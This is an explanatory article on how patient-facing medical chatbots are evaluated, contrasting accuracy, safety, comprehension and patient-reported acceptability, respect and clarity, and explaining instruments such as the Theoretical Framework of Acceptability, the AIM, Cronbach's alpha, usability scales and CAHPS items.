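# Evaluating conversational AI in healthcare: acceptability, respectfulness and clarity as outcomes, and the limits of self-reported ratings

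## What can be measured when an AI talks to patients

Conversational AI is software that exchanges text or speech with a person over several turns. Clinicians use some of it to draft notes or search records, while patient-facing systems talk to patients by phone, in an app or through a hospital's website. Researchers who test patient-facing systems usually ask patients afterwards for their opinion, and patients often say the system was acceptable, respectful and clear. These answers are only one kind of evidence about a medical conversation, though they are the easiest to collect.

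About 32% of US adults say they use AI chatbots for health information or advice, according to a March 2026 poll by the health policy organisation KFF, cited by the American Hospital Association in *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026). OpenAI says more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, the managed-care journal AJMC (2026) reported in January. Most of these people use a general-purpose chatbot on their own, but hospitals and clinics have begun to offer systems for particular tasks.

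### Present uses

A conversational AI can take a patient's history before a visit, asking about symptoms, past illnesses and medicines so that the clinician starts the appointment informed. Google's AMIE does this by text chat. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried it with patients who had urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic.

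Screening for disease in people without symptoms depends on reaching those who are overdue and preparing them for the test. WellSpan Health, a health system in Pennsylvania and Maryland, uses a voice agent named Ana for part of its outreach. According to *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), Ana held nearly 2 million conversations in the thirteen months to September 2025, some of them in campaigns to close "care gaps" (missed checks or treatments). In one pilot, an AI agent coached patients by phone through preparing for a colonoscopy.

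Patients also want someone to explain their test results. In March 2026, Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut added PatientGPT, a chatbot it built with K Health, to its patient portal. PatientGPT draws on the patient's medical record, explains laboratory results in plain language and can arrange a visit. By May it had held nearly 400 conversations. In August, Atlantic Health (2026), a New Jersey health system, announced a gradual release of its own version.

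The most delicate of the four main uses is discussing goals of care, meaning what a seriously ill person hopes treatment will achieve and what they want to avoid. ED GOAL-AI, a voice agent, has these conversations with emergency department patients. Other systems check on people with chronic illness, ask whether they are taking their medicines, or follow up after a hospital stay. *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management* lists all three of these uses.

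Research on health chatbots has grown fast, but little of it observes patients in conversation. Wang, RW and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, sorted 286 studies by the evidence they contained. A study could fall into several categories. In 184 studies (64.3%), researchers graded the chatbot's output, typically its replies to questions they had written themselves. In 127 (44.4%), people reported their attitudes or past use. Only 45 (15.7%) had people converse with a chatbot under a study protocol, and 7 (2.4%) documented use that no researcher had directed. The search ended in July 2025, so the review doesn't cover the hospital launches of 2026, but the proportions explain why a trial with real patients attracts notice even when it reports only their ratings.

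### Four families of outcome

Whether such a conversation went well is really several questions, and different people are in a position to answer them.

| Family | What it asks | Who can observe it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Do the system's statements agree with a reference standard, such as the final diagnosis? | Clinicians or trained coders reading the transcript; a chart reviewer | Any time after the conversation; for a diagnosis, often weeks later |
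| Safety | Did anything harm the patient, or could it have, by criteria fixed in advance? | A clinician watching live; a transcript reader; a chart reviewer; the patient, for harms the patient notices | During the conversation and for weeks afterwards |
| Comprehension and later behaviour | Can the patient explain the information back? What did the patient then do? | A tester, for comprehension; records or the patient, for behaviour | Minutes later for comprehension; days to months for behaviour |
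| Patient experience | Did the patient find the system acceptable, respectful and clear? | The patient | Usually within minutes |

A single trial can use several of these observers. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, assigned adults who wanted to prepare for a doctor's visit either to a chatbot with a structured routine or to a minimally instructed chatbot running on the same language model. Participants rated the experience immediately after the conversation. Three primary care clinicians, who did not know the study design, later graded a sample of transcripts for safety, appropriateness, comprehensiveness and fit to the patient. After 14 days, the researchers asked participants whether they had seen a clinician and raised the topics they had prepared. Of 866 conversations, 460 were followed by an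 immediate survey response and 95 by a response at 14 days. Participants had seen a clinician in only 59 of those 95 cases. Behaviour is much harder to track than opinion, and even in this trial the researchers had only participants' own reports of it.

Measuring accuracy requires a standard outside the conversation. For a diagnosis, that usually means waiting for tests and later visits to confirm it; Brodeur and colleagues waited eight weeks before taking the final diagnosis from the chart. Patients can seldom supply such a standard, and some researchers design their surveys with this in mind. *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, by Huang, Cecil and colleagues, asked 191 caregivers to rate chatbot answers about children's infections. The survey left out every quality that takes medical expertise to judge, such as agreement with clinical guidelines or the potential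 for harm, but it kept an item called "accuracy", defined as the perceived correctness of the response. "Accuracy" can therefore mean agreement with a diagnosis in one paper and a layperson's impression in another.

More kinds of observer can assess safety, but each can miss something. A clinician watching live can stop a dangerous conversation, but only if the danger is visible at the time. Someone reading the transcript can catch bad advice even if it hurt nobody. *Is Patient-Facing AI a Trusted Source of Information for Patients?* (Cheney, 2026) reports that Hartford HealthCare staff analysed 200 patient interactions this way, for quality and safety, before the organisation offered PatientGPT to all its patients. A chart reviewer can find an injury if the patient sought care somewhere whose records the reviewer can open.

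Patients can report the harms they notice. *Development and Preliminary Evaluation of the Patient–Artificial Intelligence Rating Instrument* (Rodman, Lowe and colleagues, 2026) describes a questionnaire with twelve items on communication and engagement, plus a separately scored question about perceived harm. Answers to the harm question had almost no correlation with the total score (0.09, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because it comes from 46 ratings by 14 people, and 44 of those ratings reported no harm. With so few reports of harm, the study could have missed almost any relation.

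Comprehension is easy to confuse with clarity. Judith Miller, a 76-year-old from Milwaukee, said in the KFF Health News article *An AI Assistant Can Interpret Those Lab Results for You* that the chatbot Claude had given her "a clear understanding" of two unusual values in her blood work. She was reporting clarity; to establish comprehension, someone would have to ask her what the values meant and compare her explanation with a correct one. Accuracy does not establish comprehension either, since patients may misunderstand a technically accurate answer, as *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* acknowledges about its own expert scoring.

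The systematic review *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* describes a trial by Aydin and colleagues that measured both comprehension and satisfaction. The trial compared patients who learned about coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, from a physician with patients who could ask GPT-3.0 questions. The two groups were about equally satisfied, but the chatbot group understood the risks better, a difference that satisfaction scores alone would not have shown.

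Patient experience is the only family of outcomes on which the patient is the proper authority. It includes acceptability (how far people consider an intervention appropriate, though researchers still debate this definition), respectfulness, clarity and general satisfaction. Scores on these measures can differ. In a simulated consent consultation with GPT-4 by Teasdale and colleagues, which the same review covers, 86% of participants thought the information was clear and 57% felt respected.

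### How to read a rating

Most figures for patient experience come from five-point items. The patient reads a question or statement, such as "The chatbot treated me with respect", and picks one of five ordered answers, from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5). Researchers then report either the mean score, which is the average of the answers, or the top-box score, which is the share of respondents who chose the most favourable answer. Some researchers count the two most favourable answers, as Tan and colleagues did when they called any rating of 4 or 5 positive.

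The choice between the mean and the top-box score can change how two chatbots compare. If 100 patients rate one chatbot and all pick 4, the mean is 4.0 and the top-box score, the share who pick 5, is 0%. If another 100 patients rate a second chatbot and 75 pick 5 while 25 pick 1, the mean is still 4.0 but the top-box score is 75%. The mean doesn't show that a quarter of the second group were unhappy, and the top-box score makes the first chatbot look like a failure even though nobody disliked it.

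A small difference in mean ratings is also easier to picture as a difference in the percentage of patients who chose the top answer. *Conversational Medical AI* (2024) describes a randomized experiment in which patients rated the clarity of information at 3.73 out of 4 with a physician-supervised chatbot and 3.62 with standard care. If no patient had answered below 3, those means would correspond to 73% and 62% choosing the top answer. That gap of 11 percentage points would describe the same answers as the 0.11-point gap in means.

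Many studies of patient-facing AI are single-arm studies, in which every participant gets the intervention and there is no comparison group. These studies can't separate the effect of the intervention from what would have happened without it. The trial by Tan and colleagues did have a comparison group. After using a structured chatbot, 73.8% of respondents felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those who used a minimally instructed chatbot, so the structured routine accounts for about 17 percentage points. A single-arm study of the structured chatbot would have reported only the 73.8%. Even the 57.0% is hard to interpret, because nobody in the trial prepared without a chatbot, and some of these people would presumably have felt ready anyway.

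Each of these percentages also comes from a limited number of people, and a confidence interval shows how far chance alone might have moved it. In the colonoscopy pilot, the agent contacted 1,627 patients who had opted in to coaching, and 30.8% of them completed full conversations (95% confidence interval 28.6% to 33.0%). If researchers repeated the pilot many times with new patients from the same population and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true share. A common approximation of the interval for a percentage *p* from *n* people is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), with *p* written as a fraction, and it reproduces the published interval here. With 100 patients instead of 1,627, the interval would have run from about 22% to 40%. Of the 149 studies with human participants that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 73 enrolled fewer than 100 people.

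The interval accounts only for chance variation. It would be just as narrow if the patients who opted in differed greatly from those who declined, or if the question measured the wrong thing.

### A polite, clear and wrong answer

An invented case illustrates the four families. A man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks his clinic's chatbot whether he may take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot greets him by name, asks how long the knee has hurt and says it is sorry he is in pain. Then it tells him, in two short sentences, that ibuprofen at the usual dose is fine with his other medicines. This is wrong, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. In an on-screen survey, he gives the chatbot a 5 each for respect, clarity and overall satisfaction, then goes to take the ibuprofen.

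If a pharmacist reads this transcript and compares it with prescribing guidance, they will mark the answer as inaccurate, and the error will count in the accuracy results. A safety review will also count it if the criteria include advice that could have caused harm. If the criteria include only actual injuries, the review will count the error only if the patient bleeds and the reviewer can see the record of it.

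A comprehension score depends on whether the tester checks a patient's answers against what the chatbot said or against medical fact. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a man taking warfarin that ibuprofen is safe for him. He would get full marks for repeating this accurately, but would answer wrongly if asked whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. Behaviour is ambiguous in a similar way, because a study of adherence would record a success if he followed the advice.

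He rated the chatbot accurately, since it was courteous and easy to understand, but his ratings do not show that its advice was wrong. If the survey had asked whether the information was correct, he would probably have given another 5, because he did not know the answer himself. He might respond differently two weeks later if he had been in hospital in the meantime. It is just as possible that he would give a 3 to a curt chatbot that correctly told him to avoid ibuprofen and ring the pharmacist.

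Tan and colleagues found no significant correlations between what participants reported and how clinicians graded the same conversations, after correcting for the number of comparisons. They concluded that satisfaction is not a proxy for clinical quality, but their data support a weaker claim. They were testing for correlations stronger than 0.30, so they could have missed a weaker one. The clinicians also judged more than nine in ten of the graded conversations safe throughout, which left few unsafe ones for checking whether participants rated those lower.

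High patient ratings should at least show that patients had a good experience, but only if those who responded were frank and those who didn't would have answered similarly. Whether the ratings also reflect accuracy, safety or comprehension depends on whether patients rate good advice higher than bad advice when both come in the same friendly tone.

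## Acceptability: definitions and questionnaires

The word "acceptable" can mean that patients liked a chatbot or merely that they stayed to the end, so an acceptability rating means little unless we know what patients were asked. *Acceptability of healthcare interventions* (Sekhon, Cartwright and Francis, 2017) identified 43 systematic reviews from 2000 to 2016 with some form of the word in their titles. None explicitly defined acceptability. Twenty-three assessed it by behaviour, such as how many patients dropped out, 12 by what people reported about their feelings or perceptions, and eight by both. No review set a dropout rate above which a treatment would count as unacceptable.

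Dropping out is an ambiguous sign of acceptability. Sekhon and colleagues point out that a patient may leave a treatment they find acceptable because they already feel better. In an emergency department, a patient may stop using a chatbot because it annoys them or because a porter has come to take them for an X-ray.

### The theoretical framework of acceptability

Sekhon and colleagues therefore built a theoretical framework of acceptability. They grouped similar variables from the 43 reviews and named each group. Measures of how patients felt about a treatment, for instance, became "affective attitude". They then compared the groups with psychological theories of health behaviour to see what was missing, and added beliefs about control, which they developed into the component they call self-efficacy. They removed the intention to take part because they expected acceptability to predict it,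 and a measure that already contained intention would do so trivially. They admit that choosing among so many theories was selective and open to bias.

The Theoretical Framework of Acceptability defines acceptability as how far the people who deliver or receive an intervention consider it appropriate, based on the thoughts and feelings they have or expect to have about it. The framework has seven components.

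| Component | Meaning | Example with health AI |
|---|---|---|
| Affective attitude | How a person feels about taking part | A patient enjoys talking to a voice agent |
| Burden | How much effort taking part seems to require | A patient with a migraine struggles to read a chatbot's long messages |
| Ethicality | How well the intervention fits the person's values | A patient believes that only a human should ask about dying |
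| Intervention coherence | How well the person understands the intervention and how it works | A patient knows that the chatbot is taking a history for the doctor and won't make a diagnosis |
| Opportunity costs | What the person must give up to take part | A patient loses time with a visiting daughter while answering questions |
| Perceived effectiveness | How likely the intervention seems to achieve its purpose | A patient thinks the chatbot's advice will help a sore knee |
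| Self-efficacy | The person's confidence that they can do what taking part requires | A patient with a tremor doubts that they can type the answers |

A patient can rate some components high and others low. For example, a patient might find a voice agent pleasant and easy to use but still object to a machine raising the subject of death. Averaging all seven components would make this patient look mildly content.

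Patients can also judge an intervention's acceptability before they try it. Sekhon and colleagues distinguish this anticipated acceptability from experienced acceptability, which is based on what has happened so far. Acceptability therefore differs from satisfaction, which patients can judge only after using a chatbot. Someone halfway through a month of daily check-in calls can hold both judgements, having found the calls irritating but expecting to get used to them. Anticipated acceptability also affects who enters a study, because patients who expect to dislike a chatbot can decline to take part and will then never rate the experience.

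*Application of the Theoretical Framework of Acceptability in healthcare interventions* (Ghiglieri, McCullough and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 165 uses of the framework, more than half of them plans in trial registries. Researchers measured acceptability, or planned to, only after the intervention in 116 uses (70%) and only before it in six.

Sekhon, Cartwright and Francis (2022) describe a questionnaire for the framework in *Development of a theory-informed questionnaire to assess the acceptability of healthcare interventions*. They collected 138 items from earlier studies, discarded 107 and wrote new ones, ending with one item for each component and one for overall acceptability. They included the overall item because nobody knows how much weight each component deserves, so a researcher can't simply add up the seven component scores.

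To test the wording, they adapted the items to the COVID-19 vaccine and had 20 people think aloud while answering. Everyone understood the items on feelings, effort, effectiveness and opportunity costs. But five of the ten people who had already had a first dose questioned an item about moral consequences. Researchers also seem to find ethicality awkward. In 22 of the cases that Ghiglieri and colleagues reviewed, researchers used only some of the components, and in 15 of those they left out ethicality. With health AI, leaving it out could miss an important objection, because people may object to confiding in a machine for reasons unrelated to how pleasant or easy the conversation was.

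### Acceptability beside appropriateness and feasibility

Implementation science, the study of how to get effective treatments into routine use, defines acceptability more narrowly. In *Outcomes for implementation research* (2011), Enola Proctor's group listed eight outcomes for judging whether a new practice has been implemented successfully. Acceptability is the perception that the practice is agreeable, palatable or satisfactory. Appropriateness is its perceived fit with a setting, a person or a problem, and feasibility is how successfully people can carry it out in a particular setting. The other five are adoption, fidelity to the original design, cost, penetration (how much of the eligible population it reaches) and sustainability.

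Sekhon and colleagues define an acceptable intervention as one that people consider appropriate, whereas Proctor's group holds that people can find a treatment appropriate and still not accept it. For example, a patient who often forgets his tablets and gets a daily reminder call from a voice agent may agree that the calls suit his problem but still resent them. Under Proctor's definition, he finds the agent appropriate but unacceptable. Under Sekhon's, he rates it high on perceived effectiveness and low on affective attitude, and both count towards acceptability. Two studies using different definitions could therefore describe his opinion accurately and report different levels of acceptability.

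Proctor's group also separated acceptability from satisfaction, but in a different way from Sekhon and colleagues. For Proctor's group, satisfaction concerns the whole service, including waiting times and the state of the building, while acceptability concerns one particular treatment. A patient may therefore be dissatisfied after waiting six hours in an emergency department but still find the chatbot acceptable.

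Acceptability has become the most often studied of the eight outcomes. *Ten years of implementation outcomes research* (Proctor, Bunger and colleagues, 2023) found 400 studies that cited the 2011 paper and measured at least one of its outcomes, and just over half of them examined acceptability. Researchers may favour it partly because they can measure a perception with a short questionnaire, whereas measuring adoption or penetration requires records of what people did.

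### The Acceptability of Intervention Measure

*Psychometric assessment of three newly developed implementation outcome measures* (Weiner, Lewis and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known short questionnaire of this kind, the Acceptability of Intervention Measure (AIM). Respondents rate four statements about an intervention, which are that it meets their approval, that it is appealing, that they like it and that they welcome it. The five-point scale runs from "completely disagree" to "completely agree", and researchers usually report the mean. The AIM has two companion scales, also with four items each. On the Intervention Appropriateness Measure, respondents rate whether the intervention is fitting, suitable, applicable and a good match. On the Feasibility of Intervention Measure, they rate whether it is implementable, possible, doable and easy to use.

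Weiner and colleagues started with 31 candidate statements. They gave 36 implementation scientists and 27 mental health professionals the three definitions and asked them to match each statement to a definition and rate their confidence. Correct matches counted as positive and wrong ones as negative, so a statement could score from −1 to 1. "I like this EBP" (an evidence-based practice) had a median score of 0.8. "This EBP is pretty good" scored 0, which means the judges could not reliably place it.

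Weiner and colleagues kept the five strongest statements for each scale and tested them on 326 mental health counsellors. Each counsellor read one of six short stories about a therapist who was considering whether to track clients' progress with regular questionnaires. The stories differed in how acceptable, appropriate and feasible the therapist found the idea, and the counsellors rated the therapist's opinion, not their own. One acceptability statement, that the therapist had no objection, fit poorly with the others, so the researchers dropped it. This made the scale more uniform, but the dropped statement may matter when the respondents are patients, because a person in pain may tolerate a chatbot's questions without finding them appealing.

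In this testing, no patients rated care they had just received. The AIM's published reliability figures describe how counsellors rated a fictional colleague, though the measure may still suit patients.

### Cronbach's alpha

The figure that researchers most often quote for such a scale is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the answers to its items go together. For a scale of *k* items:

α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total scores)

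If five patients rate a chatbot on the Acceptability of Intervention Measure (AIM), the variance of their ratings is the sum of the squared distances from the mean, divided here by four, one less than the number of patients.

| Patient | Approve | Appealing | Like | Welcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 17 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 18 |
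| E | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Variance | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 17.2 |

The item variances add up to 5.0, so alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 5.0/17.2), or 0.95. If answers to the four items were unrelated, the variance of the totals would also be about 5.0 and alpha would be close to 0. The variance of the totals is 17.2 because patients who give one item a high score tend to give the others high scores too.

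Weiner and colleagues found an alpha of 0.85 for the AIM, 0.91 for the appropriateness scale and 0.89 for the feasibility scale. Researchers commonly regard 0.7 as adequate. To see whether ratings were stable over time, the team had 95 of the counsellors read the same story again, typically about seven weeks after the first survey. The two sets of AIM ratings correlated at 0.80 after correction for estimated measurement error. The published alphas imply an uncorrected correlation of about 0.67. Another 97 counsellors read the opposite story, and their ratings moved in the expected direction, so the scale can register a change.

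A high alpha does not show that a scale measures the right thing. Four rewordings of "the chatbot had a pleasant voice" would produce a very high alpha, even if a researcher labelled the scale "acceptability" or "quality of care". Careless answers can also raise alpha. If every patient ticks the same number for all four items without reading them, alpha is exactly 1, provided that the number is not the same for all patients.

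Alpha also rises with the number of items. If the items have equal variances and an average correlation of 0.5, a four-item scale has an alpha of 0.80 and a sixteen-item scale has an alpha of 0.94, though the longer scale may not measure the intended concept any better.

A high alpha also does not prove that the items share a single underlying cause. Muteebwa, Muwanguzi and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric evaluations of the Theoretical Framework of Acceptability (TFA)*, asked 377 girls and young women in Uganda about HIV self-testing, with one item for each of the seven components. Alpha was 0.889, but a model in which one general attitude explained all seven answers fitted the data very badly, scoring 0.173 on an index where Weiner and colleagues had looked for at least 0.95. The misfit is so extreme that it may reflect a fault in the analysis. Other results from the same data suggest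 a single attitude, as Muteebwa and colleagues conclude, but alpha alone could not establish this.

### Can respondents tell the three outcomes apart?

If acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility are separate, people should be able to rate a practice high on one and low on another. In *Blurring the lines*, Fehlberg, Stark and colleagues (2024) tested this with clinicians in an Australian programme of genetic testing for critically ill infants and children. The programme also offered families additional results unrelated to the child's illness. Clinical geneticists and genetic counsellors rated this offer on Weiner's three scales, 53 before it began and 40 afterwards. The researchers also interviewed 14 clinicians.

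The average scores were nearly identical, between 3.30 and 3.56 out of 5 for all three outcomes at both times. The correlations between outcomes ranged from 0.52 to 0.81 in the results section (0.54 to 0.78 in the abstract). Acceptability and appropriateness were the most strongly correlated. Feasibility was somewhat less correlated with the other two, especially after the clinicians had gained experience, when its correlation with acceptability fell from 0.65 to 0.52 and with appropriateness from 0.73 to 0.59. The surveys were anonymous and the two groups only partly the same, so these drops may not reflect anyone changing their mind. In the interviews, clinicians mixed up the outcomes even when the interviewer had just defined them and asked about one at a time, and one clinician said that they formed a Venn diagram.

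A well-made service may be likeable, suitable and practical all at once, so a high correlation between these ratings doesn't by itself prove that respondents confuse them. Weiner's stories offer a better test because the researchers decided in advance in which stories the outcomes should differ. When a story made acceptability and appropriateness both high or both low, the counsellors' ratings of the two correlated at 0.81. When it made one high and the other low, the correlation fell to 0.36. The counsellors had noticed the difference, but the correlation was still positive, so one judgement probably influenced the other. The evidence is incomplete because a design error left out two of the eight planned stories, both of which would have made one outcome high and the other low.

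All these respondents were professionals who knew the work involved. Patients might be less able to distinguish between the outcomes, particularly feasibility. A patient can say whether a chatbot was easy to use, but not whether the clinic has the staff to act on the information it collects. Completion rates, duration and interruptions are better evidence of feasibility than a patient's opinion.

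Fehlberg and colleagues note that none of the three scales has an agreed pass mark, and that higher scores are just treated as better. Ghiglieri and colleagues also found no shared way of interpreting scores on Sekhon's questionnaire. A team that didn't set a threshold before seeing its data can therefore call its chatbot acceptable whether the mean score is 3.4 or 3.9.

### Usability scales

Many chatbot studies measure usability (how easily people can operate a system) instead of acceptability. *Usability and User Experience Assessment of Health Care Conversational Agents* (Pavão, Bastardo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 127 studies and found that the System Usability Scale (SUS) was the most common instrument. The SUS has ten items, covering topics such as complexity, ease of use and the user's confidence, and gives a score out of 100. Text chatbots scored higher than voice agents and animated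 characters, but the studies differed too much in patients and tasks to show that text was the reason. Pavão and colleagues also warn that the SUS may miss the quality of the conversation.

A similar doubt led to the Chatbot Usability Questionnaire (CUQ). In *Usability testing of a healthcare chatbot* (2019), Holmes, Moorhead and colleagues asked whether conventional methods suit conversational systems, and used the CUQ for the first time. According to Ulster University's *Chatbot Usability Questionnaire*, the CUQ has eight items on positive aspects of a chatbot and eight on negative ones, and is again scored out of 100. The items cover the chatbot's personality, how it introduces itself, the user's experience and how it handles errors. One item states that the chatbot's responses were not relevant. Ulster University acknowledges that only 26 people took part in the validation.

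Some researchers report a usability score as acceptability. *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* (June 2026) used the Chatbot Usability Questionnaire (CUQ) to evaluate the "acceptability" of a chatbot named Alex. Usability contributes to acceptability, mainly by reducing burden, but a patient can find a chatbot easy to use and still not want it involved in their care.

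Unlike the AIM, the SUS has a familiar benchmark, a score of 68. *Toward a Conversational Agent to Support the Self-Management of Adults*, a study of people with sickle cell disease, describes 68 as the line between above and below average. *Assessing the Feasibility, Usability, Acceptability, and Efficacy of an AI Chatbot*, a 2026 study of a sleep chatbot, measured usability with the CUQ but describes 68 as the usual threshold for acceptable usability. The second study therefore gives the number a different meaning and applies it to a different questionnaire. An average only places a system among others that people have rated, so it can't show how usable a medical chatbot needs to be.

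### What each instrument covers

Fehlberg and colleagues match all four AIM items to one component of Sekhon's framework, affective attitude. The other entries in this table are based on the content of the items.

| Component | AIM | Sekhon's questionnaire | SUS | CUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affective attitude | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Burden | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ethicality | No | Yes | No | No |
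| Intervention coherence | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Opportunity costs | No | Yes | No | No |
| Perceived effectiveness | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Self-efficacy | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |

A single question, such as how acceptable the chatbot was overall, doesn't fit into the table because each patient decides which components to consider. One patient may answer about effort and another about privacy, and the researcher can't tell which. Single items are also noisier. Under the same assumptions as in the alpha example, an item that correlates with similar items at 0.5 has a reliability of 0.5 alone, compared with 0.80 for a scale of four such items.

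There is still a good case for short measures for sick patients. Answering sixteen items, half of them negative, takes concentration, and a patient may be in pain, short of sleep or waiting for a scan. Tired patients may skip items or tick down one column, and ticking down one column can raise alpha while making the answers worse. A long questionnaire is also a burden, which patients may hold against the chatbot they have just used. Even among clinicians, only about half of those invited completed Fehlberg's survey, which took less than five minutes.

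Sekhon and colleagues kept to one item per component for this kind of reason. Emergency department studies of ED GOAL-AI and of a chatbot that asks about social needs used just four items. Four items can be enough to find out whether patients liked the conversation. A team that wants to know why some patients disliked it would learn more by replacing two near-synonyms, such as "like" and "welcome", with items on burden and ethicality, even though alpha would probably fall.

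### Perceived effectiveness and truth

None of these instruments has an item on whether the chatbot's statements were true. Perceived effectiveness comes closest, since false medical advice will often fail to achieve its purpose. But patients can judge effectiveness only from what they notice and what they think the purpose is. When a chatbot collects a history for a doctor, its purpose is to produce an accurate summary, which the patient may never see. The patient may therefore rate the questions as thorough without knowing that the summary left out an allergy.

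Patients can be misled even if they wait to see the result before rating a chatbot's advice. By the next morning, the man who took ibuprofen with warfarin probably has less knee pain, so he has good reason to rate the advice as effective, but he can't feel that his risk of bleeding has gone up.

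## Respectfulness and clarity: what the questions ask and what they miss

None of the four statements in the AIM mentions respect or clarity, so researchers have to ask about them separately. Many of the questions they use come from surveys about human doctors and nurses.

### Respect in patient surveys

Many American hospitals and clinics survey their patients with questionnaires from the Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (CAHPS), developed with federal health agencies. In the clinic version, *CAHPS Clinician & Group Adult Survey 3.1*, patients report whether a provider never, sometimes, usually or always showed "respect for what you had to say" in the last 12 months. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has a version for emergency departments. In a draft of it, CMS's *Emergency Room Patient Survey*, patients report how often nurses, and then doctors,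 treated them "with courtesy and respect" during one visit. According to CMS's *Emergency Department CAHPS (ED CAHPS)*, the survey is for patients who go home afterwards. They account for about 90% of visits, but the rest include many of the sickest patients.

The two wordings can produce different answers about the same conversation. Suppose a chatbot greets a woman by name, thanks her for every reply and then asks whether she has any chest pain, a minute after she described it. She could truthfully say both that it was always courteous and that it showed little respect for what she had to say. The emergency department wording also joins two qualities in one question, which leaves no good answer for a patient who found a nurse polite but condescending. A frequency scale suits a hospital stay with dozens of encounters better than a single conversation, where "usually" has no clear meaning.

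Patients seem to separate respect from clarity. HCAHPS (2026), the hospital version of the survey, reports national average top-box scores for patients discharged between July 2024 and June 2025. Doctors scored 86% for courtesy and respect, 78% for listening and 75% for explaining things. Nurses' scores were almost identical. In Teasdale's simulated consent consultation, by contrast, clarity scored higher than respect. Hospital patients and simulation participants are not comparable, but both results are a reason to ask about respect and clarity separately.

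Averaging can hide a low rating for respect. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *CAHPS Clinician and Group Survey 3.0 Measures* groups the respect item with items on clear explanations, careful listening and time spent, under the heading of communication. In *Patient Time Spent With Professional Medical Interpreters and the Care Experiences*, Torresdey, Chen and Rodriguez (2024) used an adapted four-item scale with 338 Californian patients who spoke limited English. They scored "yes, definitely" as 100, "yes, somewhat" as 50 and "no" as 0, and the average score was 93.7. With this scoring, a patient who answered "no" on respect and "yes, definitely" on the other three items would still give the clinician 75.

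The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, wrote its own questionnaire for revalidation, the regular check that a doctor remains fit to practise. After a consultation, patients rate the doctor from "poor" to "very good" on seven points. Three concern manners: being polite, making the patient feel at ease and listening. The other four are assessing the patient's condition, explaining it, involving the patient in decisions and arranging treatment. Patients also say how far they agree that the doctor will keep their information confidential and is honest and trustworthy. None of these nine items contains the word "respect".

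Campbell, Hill and colleagues (2012), in *GMC Multi-Source Feedback Study*, tested the questionnaire with 30,333 patients in England and Wales. Each patient's answers to the different items were consistent (alpha 0.865), and patients who filled it in twice, about two weeks apart, gave similar scores (intraclass correlation 0.834, where 1 is perfect agreement). But fewer than 1% of ratings fell below "satisfactory", and the researchers estimated that a doctor needs 34 completed questionnaires for a reliability of 0.70. Only one doctor had unusually low scores from both patients and colleagues, while 14 had them from patients only and 18 from colleagues only. The colleagues had rated matters such as diagnosis and prescribing, which patients can hardly judge.

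Google's researchers have used the GMC questionnaire to test AMIE since *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), in which actors played the patients. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), the actors rated the AI and human doctors almost equally for politeness (0.89 and 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1). But questions about doctors don't always suit a chatbot. In the GMC survey, at most 11% of patients chose "does not apply" for any item. Brodeur and colleagues found that when real patients rated AMIE, over 20% could not rate it on four items, including involvement in treatment decisions.

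### Respect in examiners' rubrics

The tests of AMIE also use rubrics, scoring guides that describe what earns a low or high mark. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) traces one to the Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills (PACES), which the UK's Royal College of Physicians uses to examine history-taking. Another, drawn from published best practices for patient-centred communication, covers broad tasks such as fostering a relationship with the patient, so respect is only part of a larger judgement.

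PACES mentions respect in an item on the patient's welfare. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) reproduces the wording. The lowest rating is for a doctor who causes discomfort and "jeopardises patient safety", and the highest is for one who "treats patient respectfully and sensitively and ensures comfort, safety and dignity". Because respect and safety share a scale, no rating describes the chatbot that told a man on warfarin he could take ibuprofen, which was respectful but put him in danger. A rater who noticed only its manner might give it a 5, while a pharmacist might give it a 1. Any study that uses the item needs to report who did the rating, since an untrained rater's 5 could otherwise be mistaken for evidence of safety.

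### Feeling heard and understood

Palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering in serious illness, has a measure called Feeling Heard and Understood that covers more than politeness. Two versions share that name.

The earlier version is a single question. Gramling, Stanek and colleagues (2016), in *Feeling Heard and Understood*, asked hospital patients with advanced cancer how much they had "felt heard and understood by the doctors, nurses and hospital staff" over the past two days, with five possible answers from "completely" to "not at all". Of the 160 patients who answered before a palliative care consultation, 87% answered again the day after it. Their answers covered the whole scale and did not cluster at the top, which is unusual for this kind of question and gives researchers some chance of telling good care from better care.

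Answers improved after the consultation, but the consultation may not explain all of the improvement. The second time, the question covered only "today" instead of the past two days. *Feeling heard and understood in the hospital environment*, a later report on the same question, found that 56% of patients who had started below the top answer felt more heard and understood the next day. This figure excludes patients who started at the top, whose answers could not have risen. Some of the rest would probably have given a higher answer the next day even without a consultation.

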